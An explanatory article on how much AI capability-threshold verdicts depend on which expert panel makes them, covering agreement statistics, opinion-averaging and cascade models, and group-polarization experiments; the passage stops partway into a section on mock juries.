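# How much AI risk judgments depend on which panel makes them

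## What panel dependence is and how it is measured

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing the work of the company's own researchers. Several have set capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or other action. A panel usually decides whether a model has reached a threshold. A panel is a small group that considers shared evidence and produces a joint judgment or individual judgments after discussion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes the expert recommendations on safeguards.

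Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the AI company Anthropic released in September. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model reaches CB-1, and treated this one as having done so as a precaution. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had already called the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

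Part of the evidence came from experts who worked through weapons scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight equal to a world-leading expert's). Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Each expert scored a scenario developed with the model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the sessions rather than between the experts. Still, the company would have seen noticeably different results from a chemistry panel without the third chemist.

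Judgments about automated research have a similar basis. For Claude Opus 4.6, scores on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were too high to be informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but thought the company's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of trouble. In November, METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" about the newer Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

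Outsiders reading these documents cannot see what a second group of the same standing would have concluded from the same evidence. METR came fairly close to being such a group, but it was reviewing a verdict already in print. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish the evidence itself, because others can hardly tell from a high-level judgment alone whether the evaluators investigated well or concluded sensibly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2 on his own in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He accepted the company's decision on CB-2, rejected its decision on automated research, and asked what higher score would have triggered the biology threshold. One reader with a write-up is no substitute for a panel with the full evidence, but his split verdict is a hint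 that some of these decisions would stay the same with different judges and others might not.

### The terms

Panel dependence is the extent to which a conclusion would differ if another qualified panel judged the same evidence. Measuring it requires parallel panels, which are two or more panels that judge the same material by the same procedure without contact with each other. Close agreement within a single panel does not show whether another panel would reach the same conclusion.

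Within-group convergence is the narrowing of differences among the members of one panel as they exchange views. Between-panel spread is how far apart different panels' conclusions are on the same question. Convergence within panels does not necessarily reduce the spread between them.

Panels may reach different verdicts because they have different members, which is a composition effect. For example, a panel made up mostly of virologists may read a test report differently from a panel made up mostly of software engineers, even before anyone has spoken. A discussion effect comes from what happens while the members talk, such as who speaks first or which objection nobody raises. The same three people might well reach a different verdict if they could repeat the meeting with no memory of it. To separate the two effects, an observer needs each member's private rating from before the meeting, which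 is lost if a company keeps only the final verdict.

Group polarization is a group's tendency to move further during discussion in the direction its members already leaned. Herding is giving weight to what others have said or done at the expense of one's own evidence. Either can occur without the other, as when a panel polarizes because its members hear new arguments that mostly point one way, or herds because everyone drifts to the chair's opinion.

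*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright 2024), a philosophy paper, distinguishes two kinds of independence: deciding autonomously and having different perspectives. Herding damages autonomy, while a narrow choice of members limits the panel's perspectives. On this account, an expert who changes her mind in a meeting is still deciding autonomously if she checks a colleague's reasoning and finds it convincing, but not if she accepts the conclusion because the colleague holds it. An observer who sees only that her rating moved from 30% to 16% can't tell which happened.

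### Three panels of three

Suppose nine qualified people, split into three panels, read the same file on an AI model. Each person estimates the probability that the model would enable serious misuse, first privately and then after their panel has talked. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Panel | Before discussion (%) | Mean | After discussion (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 14, 15, 16 | 15 |
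| B | 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 39, 40, 41 | 40 |
| C | 15, 25, 35 | 25 | 24, 25, 26 | 25 |

The gap between the highest and lowest rating in each panel has shrunk from 20 points to 2, which would reassure anyone sitting in one of the panels. But the panel means, which ranged from 20 to 30, now range from 15 to 40, so the spread between panels has grown from 10 points to 25.

The share of variance that lies between panels captures both changes in one figure. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the average of all nine. Before discussion, this total is 750, of which 150 comes from the distance between the panel means and the overall average (counting each mean three times, once per member) and 600 from the distance between members and their own panel's mean. The between-panel share is therefore 20%. After discussion, the total is 956, with 950 between panels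 and 6 within them, so the between-panel share rises to about 99%.

The starting figure of 20% is unremarkable, because dealing the same nine numbers at random into three groups would put 25% of the variance between the groups on average. Before the talk, an observer who knew which panel a rating came from could infer very little about the rating, but afterwards they could infer nearly everything about it.

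Of the 25-point final gap between the panels, 10 points existed before discussion because of who was on each panel, and the other 15 emerged during discussion. This split is rough because discussion may amplify initial differences. Panel A started below the nine-person average of 25% and fell, while Panel B started above it and rose. Both panels therefore polarized relative to that average, but only Panel A polarized relative to 50%, because Panel B moved towards 50%. A claim of polarization thus means little without a stated neutral point.

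Now suppose the company adds extra safeguards whenever a panel's mean rating is above 30%. No panel's private ratings trigger them, although Panel B's mean is exactly 30% and Panels B and C each have one member above that. After discussion, only Panel B triggers the safeguards, with every member above 30%, while no member of Panel A or C is. The company would therefore restrict the model if it had convened only Panel B and go ahead if it had convened only Panel A. In either case, the minutes would show members differing by a point or two. The average of all nine people rises only slightly, from 25% to 26.7%, and is below the threshold both before and after discussion.

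### When agreement counts as evidence

The example suggests a test for any set of parallel panels: whether discussion brings the panels closer to one another as well as bringing the members of each panel closer together. All the panels have the same file and the same question, so discussion should do both if it pools real evidence, by exposing a misread result or bringing out what one member knows. If only members of the same panel converge, their agreement is specific to that panel. If the three panels in the example had ended at means of 25, 26 and 27, the narrow ranges within them would have deserved some trust.

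The test is imperfect because members also bring knowledge that is not in the file, so two panels could reach different judgments even if each pooled its own members' knowledge perfectly. Randomly assigning members to panels helps, because any differences in knowledge between panels are then due to chance. Using a large number of panels helps more.

Research on grant reviewing has found both patterns. Earlier studies cited in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that panel discussion reduced disagreement among individual raters without making the final score more reliable. In the paper's own data, from a European Union research programme, experts nearly always worked in threes. Their independent assessments agreed closely with each other and with the score they settled on at the consensus meeting. The agreement among the independent assessments is more informative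 because the experts had not yet had a chance to persuade each other. The high quality of the submitted proposals may explain some of the agreement.

It is tempting to go further and say that agreement among people who influence one another is always worth less. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof of this in 2020, and Wright shows where it fails. By Bayes's theorem,

P(claim true | all accept) = P(claim true) × P(all accept | claim true) / P(all accept).

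If the individual members of two panels are equally likely to accept a claim, the panel whose members depend more on each other will be unanimous more often. Dellsén assumed that both panels agree equally often on true claims, which means that all the extra unanimity occurs on false ones. It would all occur on true claims if the panels instead agreed equally often on false ones.

A made-up example shows that a tightly connected panel's unanimous acceptances can be more or less reliable than a loosely connected panel's. If half of all claims are true, and a loosely connected panel unanimously accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, the claims it accepts are true 86% of the time. For a tighter panel, that figure would be 75% if it unanimously accepted 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, but 88% if it accepted 70% and 10%. Predicting whether dependence makes a panel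 more or less reliable therefore also requires a claim about how groups reason. Wright claims that groups which bring more critical viewpoints to a hypothesis are less likely to accept it in error, and that autonomy lets a group use the viewpoints it has.

Perfect agreement between parallel panels would show that their judgments are reproducible, but not that they are accurate. Gwet (2008), in *Intrarater Reliability*, uses two cholesterol readings for each of ten people and treats them, for illustration, as repeat measurements by one laboratory. The readings repeat so well that differences between the people account for 97.3% of the variation. If the laboratory's equipment had read 40 units too high every time, the figure would still be 97.3%. Similarly, ten panels can agree and all be wrong if the file leaves out the one experiment in which the model did something alarming, or if every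 qualified person learned the same mistaken rule of thumb. Disagreement is more conclusive, because when two panels give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is mistaken.

### Intraclass correlation, Krippendorff's alpha and kappa

Researchers who compare judges mostly report one of three coefficients. All of them equal 1 when judges agree perfectly.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the variance between the cases judged, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among repeated judgments of the same case. A high value means that scores differ because the cases differ. Gwet gives a formula that corrects for small numbers, and it can also be applied to the three panels by treating each panel as a case. The result is −0.09 before discussion, which is effectively zero, and 0.99 after. A high value is undesirable here because all nine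 people were judging the same model, so scores should not vary between panels. It is therefore useful to check what the groups are in any published intraclass correlation.

The coefficient also depends on how varied the cases are. *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a 2026 analysis of some 134,000 grant reviews from four funders, found that reviewers for one funder, Dam, differed least from one another yet had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18 for a single reviewer. The paper attributes this to Dam's scores having the narrowest spread, which left little difference between applications for reviewers to agree about. A safety panel judging a run of similar models, all near the same threshold, would face the same difficulty. Averaging over more judges raises reliability, but slowly. The four funders would have needed between 8 and 15 independent reviewers per application to reach 0.75, the conventional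 mark of good reliability. That estimate assumes independence. Because judges may not be independent, researchers use effective panel size, which is the number of fully independent, equally weighted judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among ratings of the same case to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled across cases. It can be used with any number of judges, with missing ratings, and with either categories or numbers. Zero means judges agree no better than shuffled ratings would, and a negative value means they do worse. The customary benchmarks are 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health, where alpha was 0.67 within panels and −0.05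 between them.

Kappa is for categories, such as "crossed" and "not crossed". It takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate that chance would give, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

In Gwet's example, a medical student examines 100 people twice for lung abnormalities. The student finds an abnormality both times in 74 people and neither time in 15, so the two rounds agree for 89% of people. But the student said "present" for 75% of people in one round and 84% in the other, and random guesses at those rates would agree 67% of the time (0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16). Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.89 − 0.67) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.67), which is 0.22/0.33, or 0.67.

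When one answer is rare, chance agreement rises and kappa can be low even if the panels agree on most cases. If two panels each judge 100 models and each flag five as dangerous, with only one model on both lists, they agree on 92 models. Two panels flagging 5% at random would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is just 0.16. With no model on both lists, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also demonstrates this combination of high agreement and negative kappa. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect appears when one outcome really is very common or when at least one judge strongly favours one answer. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that, other things being equal, kappa is highest when judges use all the categories about equally often.

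Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out one complaint, that two competent judges may call most cases negative because most cases are negative, yet kappa discounts their agreement as chance. Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. For the same 100 pairs of verdicts from the two imaginary panels with one shared flag, kappa is 0.16, the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no question at 50%, is 0.84, and Gwet's own AC1 is 0.91. For a safety decision, the plain counts are probably more useful than any of these coefficients. The two panels together flagged nine models, and for eight of them the verdict depended on which panel a company had asked.

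## Why discussion can unite a group and separate it from other groups

Panels can end up far apart even when everyone behaves reasonably. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot published the simplest model of how this happens, in which people only average one another's opinions.

### Repeated averaging

Each member of DeGroot's imaginary group starts with a number, such as the probability that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. In every round, each member replaces their number with a weighted average of the numbers that the group held in the round before. The weights stay fixed and express how much attention each member pays to each colleague and to their own earlier view. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the weights as a table T with one row per member, each row adding up to 1, so that

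opinions after round t = T × opinions after round t − 1.

The numbers converge on a single value if every member's view can reach every other member, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own view. Without the second condition, two people who each fully adopted the other's opinion would swap opinions for ever. The final value is a weighted mean of the opening opinions, and a member's weight in that mean is their influence. Influence depends on who listens to the member, and attention from an influential colleague adds more to it than the same attention from a marginal one.

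Suppose the opening opinions have independent errors, each with variance σ². Across many panels, the variance of the final value is σ² multiplied by the sum of the squared influences, and the effective panel size is 1 divided by that sum. With nine equally influential members, the sum is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9, so the effective size is 9. If one member has half the influence and the other eight split the rest equally, at 1/16 each, the sum is 1/4 + 8 × (1/16)² = 0.281, and the effective size is about 3.6.

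A chair can produce that result without being overbearing. Suppose that in each round, all nine members put 80% of their weight on their own view. The eight ordinary members put the other 20% on the chair's view, while the chair divides her 20% equally among the eight. She receives 20% from each of them but gives each only 2.5%, so she ends up with exactly half the influence.

If private ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages of nine private ratings will vary between panels with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Discussion in which all members have equal influence removes disagreement within each panel but leaves the variation between panels at 3.3. If the chair has half the influence and the other eight members share the rest equally, that variation rises to 5.3. When members are equally accurate, this kind of averaging can never bring panels closer together than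 their private averages already were, because the sum of squared influences is smallest when the influences are equal. Unequal influence makes sense if the chair is more accurate, and half the influence would be right for a chair whose typical error was about a third the size of a colleague's.

Golub and Jackson also show that how fast a group agrees is unrelated to how accurate its consensus is. If the eight members and the chair each shifted 50% of their weight per round instead of 20%, differences among the eight would halve every round instead of shrinking by a fifth, but the chair's influence would still be half. As a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if the most influential member's share of the influence shrinks towards zero.

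Real panels often don't agree on a single number. Banerjee and Compte's *Consensus and Disagreement* offers one reason. In its model, people choose how to update, and they choose DeGroot's rule only if they hear each other perfectly. With even a little noise in communication, they keep substantial weight on their first opinion in every round, so some disagreement remains.

### Errors that members share

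A panel with perfectly equal influence can still be worth much less than its headcount, since its members may have trained in the same departments or relied on the same faulty test. If the errors of every pair of members have correlation ρ, the effective size of a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine members with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent people. Doubling the panel to 18 raises this only to 3.0, and no panel, however large, can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence between many dependent sources and a few independent ones, and found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. Unequal influence lowers the number further. If a chair holds half the influence, nine members with the same correlation are worth about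 two independent people.

Comparing parallel panels can reveal an error shared within each panel, but not one shared by all of them. Suppose again that ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.3 and equal influence. If each panel comes from a different laboratory with its own blind spot, the panels' averages will scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and anyone comparing them will notice. If the whole profession has the same blind spot, the averages will still typically miss the truth by 6.1 points, but they will vary among themselves with a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, which is less than if the judges were independent.

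In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) uses studies in which researchers could check experts' numerical forecasts against the true values, and finds only modest dependence between experts in how close they came to the truth. But the experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, so occasional enormous misses can swamp an average however independent the experts are.

### Cascades

An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen what others chose does best to make the same choice, regardless of their own evidence. Some people's evidence then never enters the discussion, whereas averaging gives everyone's opening opinion at least a little weight. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, as did Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

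Suppose four reviewers take turns saying whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each starts out considering yes and no equally likely, then studies the evidence separately and reaches a private reading that has a 70% chance of being right. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the reasons. The first two to speak happen to have privately read the evidence as yes, and the last two as no.

The first two reviewers say yes. The second would have tossed a coin if her reading had been no, because the two readings would have cancelled out. The third reviewer's reading is no. He knows that the first reviewer's reading was yes and that the second's probably was, and Bayes's theorem gives him a 57% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, so he says yes. He would have said yes whatever his reading, so the fourth reviewer, whose reading is also no, learns nothing from his answer, faces the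 same calculation and says yes too. The panel is unanimous even though the readings are evenly split. If the two reviewers with negative readings had spoken first, all four would have said no.

If each reading is right with probability p, a long line of such people settles on the correct answer with probability

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

If each person alone is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), a panel whose members speak in turn would be right 75% of the time. Nine people who voted privately and took the majority would be right 90% of the time. Two separate panels that spoke in turn would contradict each other 37% of the time, compared with 18% for two panels of nine that voted privately. Only about one sequence in 500 avoids a cascade through eight speakers.

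Small changes in who speaks first, or in how speakers use their own evidence, can greatly affect a group's judgment. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if the first speaker is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else defers, so the group acts on one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which lessens this problem. The same worry arises when members of a drug advisory committee vote in turn. An overconfident second speaker, however, helps the others. If she always follows her own reading instead of tossing a coin, later speakers can tell what she saw, and the chance of a correct outcome in the example rises from 75% to 81%.

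Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts works better still. The four reviewers would then announce 70%, 84%, 70% and 50%, and the last figure is what the combined evidence supports. Finely graded answers prevent cascades because each answer shifts a little with the speaker's private evidence. Banerjee's model is an exception because a guess is rewarded only if it is exactly right, so people copy an earlier guess rather than adjust it.

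Members of most panels also explain their judgments, so the others can see their evidence. The model therefore applies best to a quick round of verdicts, or to a member who keeps a doubt to herself after hearing two confident colleagues. A consensus formed this way is fragile because everyone in it knows that it rests on little more than one person's evidence. A single new test result can overturn it, whereas a consensus that people maintain out of fear of punishment can survive much contrary evidence.

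### Two explanations of polarization

Panels can also move apart because discussion strengthens each panel's initial leaning. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) reviews the two standard explanations, drawing on a 1986 textbook by the psychologist Roger Brown.

The first mechanism is the sharing of persuasive arguments. Suppose each of a panel's three members knows two arguments that a model is dangerous and one that it is safe. The arguments for danger are all different, but everyone has the same argument for safety. After they talk, all three know six arguments for danger and one for safety, and they become more worried. A second panel with the opposite mix ends with six arguments for safety and one for danger. Everyone has learned something true, yet the panels are further apart than before. If all six people had met together, they would have had seven arguments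 on each side.

The second explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves, and to appear, as somewhat further than average in a direction their group admires. Someone who thinks of herself as unusually careful about risk may find that her colleagues on a safety panel are just as careful, and become more cautious to stay ahead of them. On a panel that prides itself on not being alarmist, she might become less cautious. This can happen without anyone exchanging arguments. Brown's review found that polarization occurs even when people learn only one another's conclusions, which fits social comparison better than the first explanation. The finding isn't decisive, because a colleague's conclusion is itself evidence.

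Either process can turn chance differences in membership into large differences in outcome. If each panel has nine members and private ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, panel averages have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, even if the profession as a whole has no lean. If discussion doubles each panel's distance from the neutral point, that rises to 6.7 points. If discussion instead pushed every panel outwards by the same number of points, panels on opposite sides of neutral would move apart, while those on the same side would keep their distance from each other. And if nearly every panel started with a strong lean in the same direction, polarization could make them agree by pushing them all to the same end of the scale.

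Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose a simpler mechanism, in which people with extreme opinions are harder to persuade. DeGroot's averaging can show this effect. Suppose three panel members give ratings of 60%, 65% and 85%, which average 70%. In each round, the first two keep half their weight on their own view, the third keeps 80%, and everyone divides the remainder equally between the other two. The third member then has five-ninths of the influence on the final rating, and the panel settles at 75%. Stubbornness gives one person's evidence too much weight here, although it protects evidence in a cascade.

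Glaeser and Sunstein add a model of conformity, in which people state a compromise between what they believe and what they think the group wants to hear. Suppose the members of two panels privately hold the same ratings of 20%, 30% and 40%, but the expected answer is 60% in the first panel and 10% in the second. If everyone states the midpoint between their own rating and the expected answer, the first panel's members say 40%, 45% and 50%, and the second's say 15%, 20% and 25%. A listener who knew about the pressure could correct for it and recover the private average of 30% in both panels, but one who took the statements at face value would infer averages of 45% and 20%. That difference comes entirely from the discussion. When listeners make this mistake and norms differ enough between groups, discussion makes opinions more alike within each group and less alike across groups.

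### When a group is right to become more extreme

A panel that converges and moves outwards has not necessarily gone wrong. People who reason by Bayes's theorem should do both when they pool separate pieces of evidence. In an example from Glaeser and Sunstein, three people estimate a quantity whose average is known to be 0, and their readings of it are 0, 1 and 2. The readings are so noisy that each person's best estimate is only a fifth of their reading, which gives private estimates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Three readings together are more reliable than one, so the right joint estimate is three-sevenths of their average, or 0.43, which is more extreme than anyone's private estimate.

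The effect can be much larger when the question is whether something is true. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, gives the rule for combining independent evidence, which for a yes-or-no question amounts to

pooled odds = prior odds × (member 1's odds / prior odds) × (member 2's odds / prior odds) × …

Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind has a dangerous ability, and each of three reviewers has found separate evidence that raises their own estimate from 10% to 20%. Each reviewer's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so pooling all three should multiply the odds by 2.25 three times and raise the probability to 56%. The reviewers would be right to leave a meeting at 56%, though an outsider who saw that each had arrived at 20% might suspect hysteria.

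Sobel goes further and shows that if nothing limits how the members' evidence fits together, any reasonable group decision is compatible with any set of private recommendations. In his example, each person sees one number that is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of all the numbers. Someone missing even one number has no useful information about the answer and recommends 0, but the group can multiply all the numbers and get it exactly. An observer who knows only the members' private recommendations and the group's decision therefore can't prove that the group made a mistake.

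Pooling evidence through discussion can widen the spread between panels judging the same case. In Glaeser and Sunstein's example, discussion multiplies the average private estimate by 15/7, so the gap between any two such panels more than doubles. Members had privately stayed close to the known average out of caution, and after talking they rely more on their panel's evidence, which differs from the next panel's. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) sets out general conditions under which the decisions of rational groups vary more than those of individuals. The test of whether discussion brings parallel panels closer together therefore has an exception, since small panels with separate evidence may move apart for good reasons. With enough members, rational panels do come together, because the combined evidence in each becomes nearly complete.

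Accuracy distinguishes rational pooling from herding. Glaeser and Sunstein compare good reasoners with Credulous Bayesians, who treat their colleagues' opinions as more independent than they are. Both kinds of reasoner become more extreme and more confident as they talk, but only Credulous Bayesians can become less accurate. The figures below apply their formulas to an invented case. The quantity being estimated varies around a known average with a standard deviation of 10 points, each person's reading has an error of 20 points, and half of that error's variance comes from a source that members share.

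| Who is judging | Share of the average reading believed | Typical error (points) | Error they expect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Ten people with one shared source, who allow for it | 31% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten people with one shared source, who ignore it | 71% | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Ten people with two shared sources (five each), who allow for them | 45% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Ten people with two shared sources (five each), who ignore them | 71% | 8.3 | 5.3 |

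Ten credulous people with one shared source do worse than any one of them would alone. They also do worse than someone who ignores the evidence and always guesses the known average, which gives a typical error of 10 points. They expect to be about twice as accurate as they are. Splitting the panel between two sources helps everyone, but it helps the credulous panel most. This agrees with Glaeser and Sunstein's general result that diverse sources help people more when they reason badly about dependence.

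They infer credulity from the fact that groups polarize even when discussion tells members almost nothing new. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on an outsider's judgment of what the members already knew. Checking accuracy directly is more convincing, but it requires questions with known answers, which threshold decisions about new AI models rarely involve. Researchers could instead test whether changing the order of speakers changes the conclusion. It should not if members are rational and fully share their evidence, but it may if the panel is in a cascade.

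Even rational people may also fail to pool all their evidence. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study people who start from different assumptions that their colleagues cannot observe. A listener who hears a high estimate has to work out whether the speaker saw alarming evidence or was alarmed to begin with. Deliberation eventually brings out all the private evidence if the starting assumptions are correlated, but if they are independent, some of it never emerges, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely.

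### What independence between experts adds

Dellsén and Wright disagree about whether this kind of mutual influence makes agreement less trustworthy. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén treats greater autonomy as equivalent to lower dependence between experts' verdicts. Wright rejects both this equivalence and the proof Dellsén built on it. Two experts who persuade each other with good arguments remain autonomous, but their verdicts now depend on each other. That dependence may even be why they are right, because each may hold half of the knowledge needed to rule out a rival hypothesis.

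Dellsén anticipated that critics might doubt his assumption that both groups agree equally often on true claims, so he offered a weaker one. It allows the more autonomous group to agree on true claims less often, as long as its greater independence compensates. Wright replies that this still assumes the dependent group's extra agreement falls disproportionately on false claims, which is the point in dispute.

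Wright's argument for independence depends on experts differing from one another. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. A panel assessing a policy's effect on unemployment would learn more from a central-bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist than from three economists at the same central bank. Wright claims only that such variety makes false agreement rarer. Agreement also becomes more trustworthy if variety reduces false agreement proportionally more than it reduces agreement overall.

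A calculation shows why neither side can settle the matter by measuring correlation alone. Once one expert has accepted a claim, a second expert's acceptance multiplies the odds that it is true by

P(second accepts | claim true, first accepts) / P(second accepts | claim false, first accepts).

Someone who always copies the first expert will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the second verdict adds nothing. Suppose another colleague hears the first expert's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true but only 30% if it is false. Her agreement triples the odds that the claim is true. A third person, who works alone and accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, only doubles those odds by agreeing. The influenced colleague's agreement is stronger evidence here because she rejects more false claims. To judge how much weight its panel's agreement deserves, a company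 would have to learn how often each member rejects a colleague's bad argument.

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disputes among experts give outsiders more reason to trust what the same experts do agree on. If a panel splits on three questions and is unanimous on a fourth, outsiders at least know that its members can disagree.

### When a diverse panel is the worse one

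*On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) shows that it can be a mistake for a company to appoint experts who disagree when those experts have agendas. In the paper's model, a decision-maker must choose a number between 0 and 1 that matches an unknown truth. Each of two experts may have discovered the truth. An expert who knows it cannot lie about it but can pretend not to know. Some experts always want the number to be as low as possible, and others always want it as high as possible.

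Suppose one expert wants the decision-maker to choose a high number and another wants a low one. Whatever the true number is, it suits exactly one of them, and that expert will reveal it if they know it. If both experts want a low number, a low true number will be revealed if either of them knows it, but neither will reveal a high one. When both stay silent, the decision-maker will suspect that they are hiding a high number and will choose a fairly high one.

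Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each expert has a 60% chance of knowing it, and the decision-maker wants to minimize the squared error. The opposed pair then gives a typical error of 0.18. If each expert's chance of knowing is independent of whether the other knows, the like-minded pair does better, at 0.17, because when one doesn't know, the other often will. If either both know or neither does, the second like-minded expert adds nothing and the error rises to 0.22, while the opposed pair's error stays at 0.18. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the opposed pair is better when the correlation is above a certain threshold, and a like-minded pair is better when it is below.

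The model is about concealment, so it has little bearing on a panel of candid people who see things differently. For experts with known interests, it implies that opposed agendas are most useful when everyone draws on the same information, and that varying both agendas and information is usually not the best choice. Agendas and information are hard to vary separately when choosing real people, because training shapes both an expert's outlook and the sources they consult. Replacing one of two industry scientists with an environmental campaigner changes both the panel's agendas and its information, and in the model those changes have opposite effects on whether the mixed panel is better.

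## Experiments on polarization and herding in small groups

Averaging, cascades and polarization can each make panels' judgments more different or more alike, depending on the conditions. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have studied these effects since the early 1960s, mostly with students and members of the public. Many of the researchers recorded participants' private opinions before discussion, so their experiments show how much discussion changed those opinions. Fewer gave the same material to enough separate groups to show how much the verdict depends on the group.

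### Shifts towards risk and caution

Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, gave twelve dilemmas to male graduate students of industrial management. In one, a man with a secure job for life has an offer from a new company with an uncertain future. The students gave the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify accepting the offer, so 3 in 10 recommends more risk than 7 in 10. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again and were free to disagree with the group.

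*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999), a review of this research, reports that 12 of the 13 groups chose riskier answers than their median member had. This contradicted the usual assumption at the time that committees compromise and play safe. Private opinions moved less uniformly, with 39% becoming riskier, 16% becoming more cautious and 45% staying the same.

Others soon repeated the result, then got the opposite with different dilemmas. Groups became more cautious about whether to marry, or whether someone with severe abdominal pain should board a plane. The shift depends on where the members start. In Stoner's data, the largest shifts came on dilemmas where members already leaned strongly towards risk, while answers that started near the middle of the scale barely moved. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the same explanation for a difference between countries. American groups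 started out risk-seeking and Taiwanese groups started out cautious, and both moved further in the direction they already leaned.

Nearly all of Stoner's groups moved in the same direction, which makes his result less worrying for panel dependence than it first appears. Anyone who consulted a second group would have received similar advice, though both groups might have been wrong in the same way. Two panels are most likely to land on opposite sides of neutral by chance when the profession as a whole is undecided, but Stoner's groups moved least on such questions.

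*The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (Moscovici and Zavalloni, 1969) showed that groups also polarize attitudes unrelated to risk. French secondary-school students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, first alone, then by agreement in small groups, then alone again. They started out mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans, and both attitudes became more extreme, so groups don't simply make people bolder or more generous. The experiment can't show whether the students' judgment got worse, though, because attitudes like these have no correct value.

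Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, *Group Polarization*, used research published between 1974 and 1982 to compare the two standard explanations, persuasive arguments and social comparison. It concluded that both contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. According to Sunstein, learning what other people chose, without hearing discussion, produces a shift about half as large as discussion does.

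Repetition also contributes to polarization. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. People who stated their view more often became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A panel that holds repeated rounds of discussion may therefore become more extreme without learning anything new.

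### Mock juries and the Colorado groups

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. The jurors considered punitive damages, payments meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Each juror first chose a figure privately, and the researchers then compared the jury's award with the median of its members' figures.

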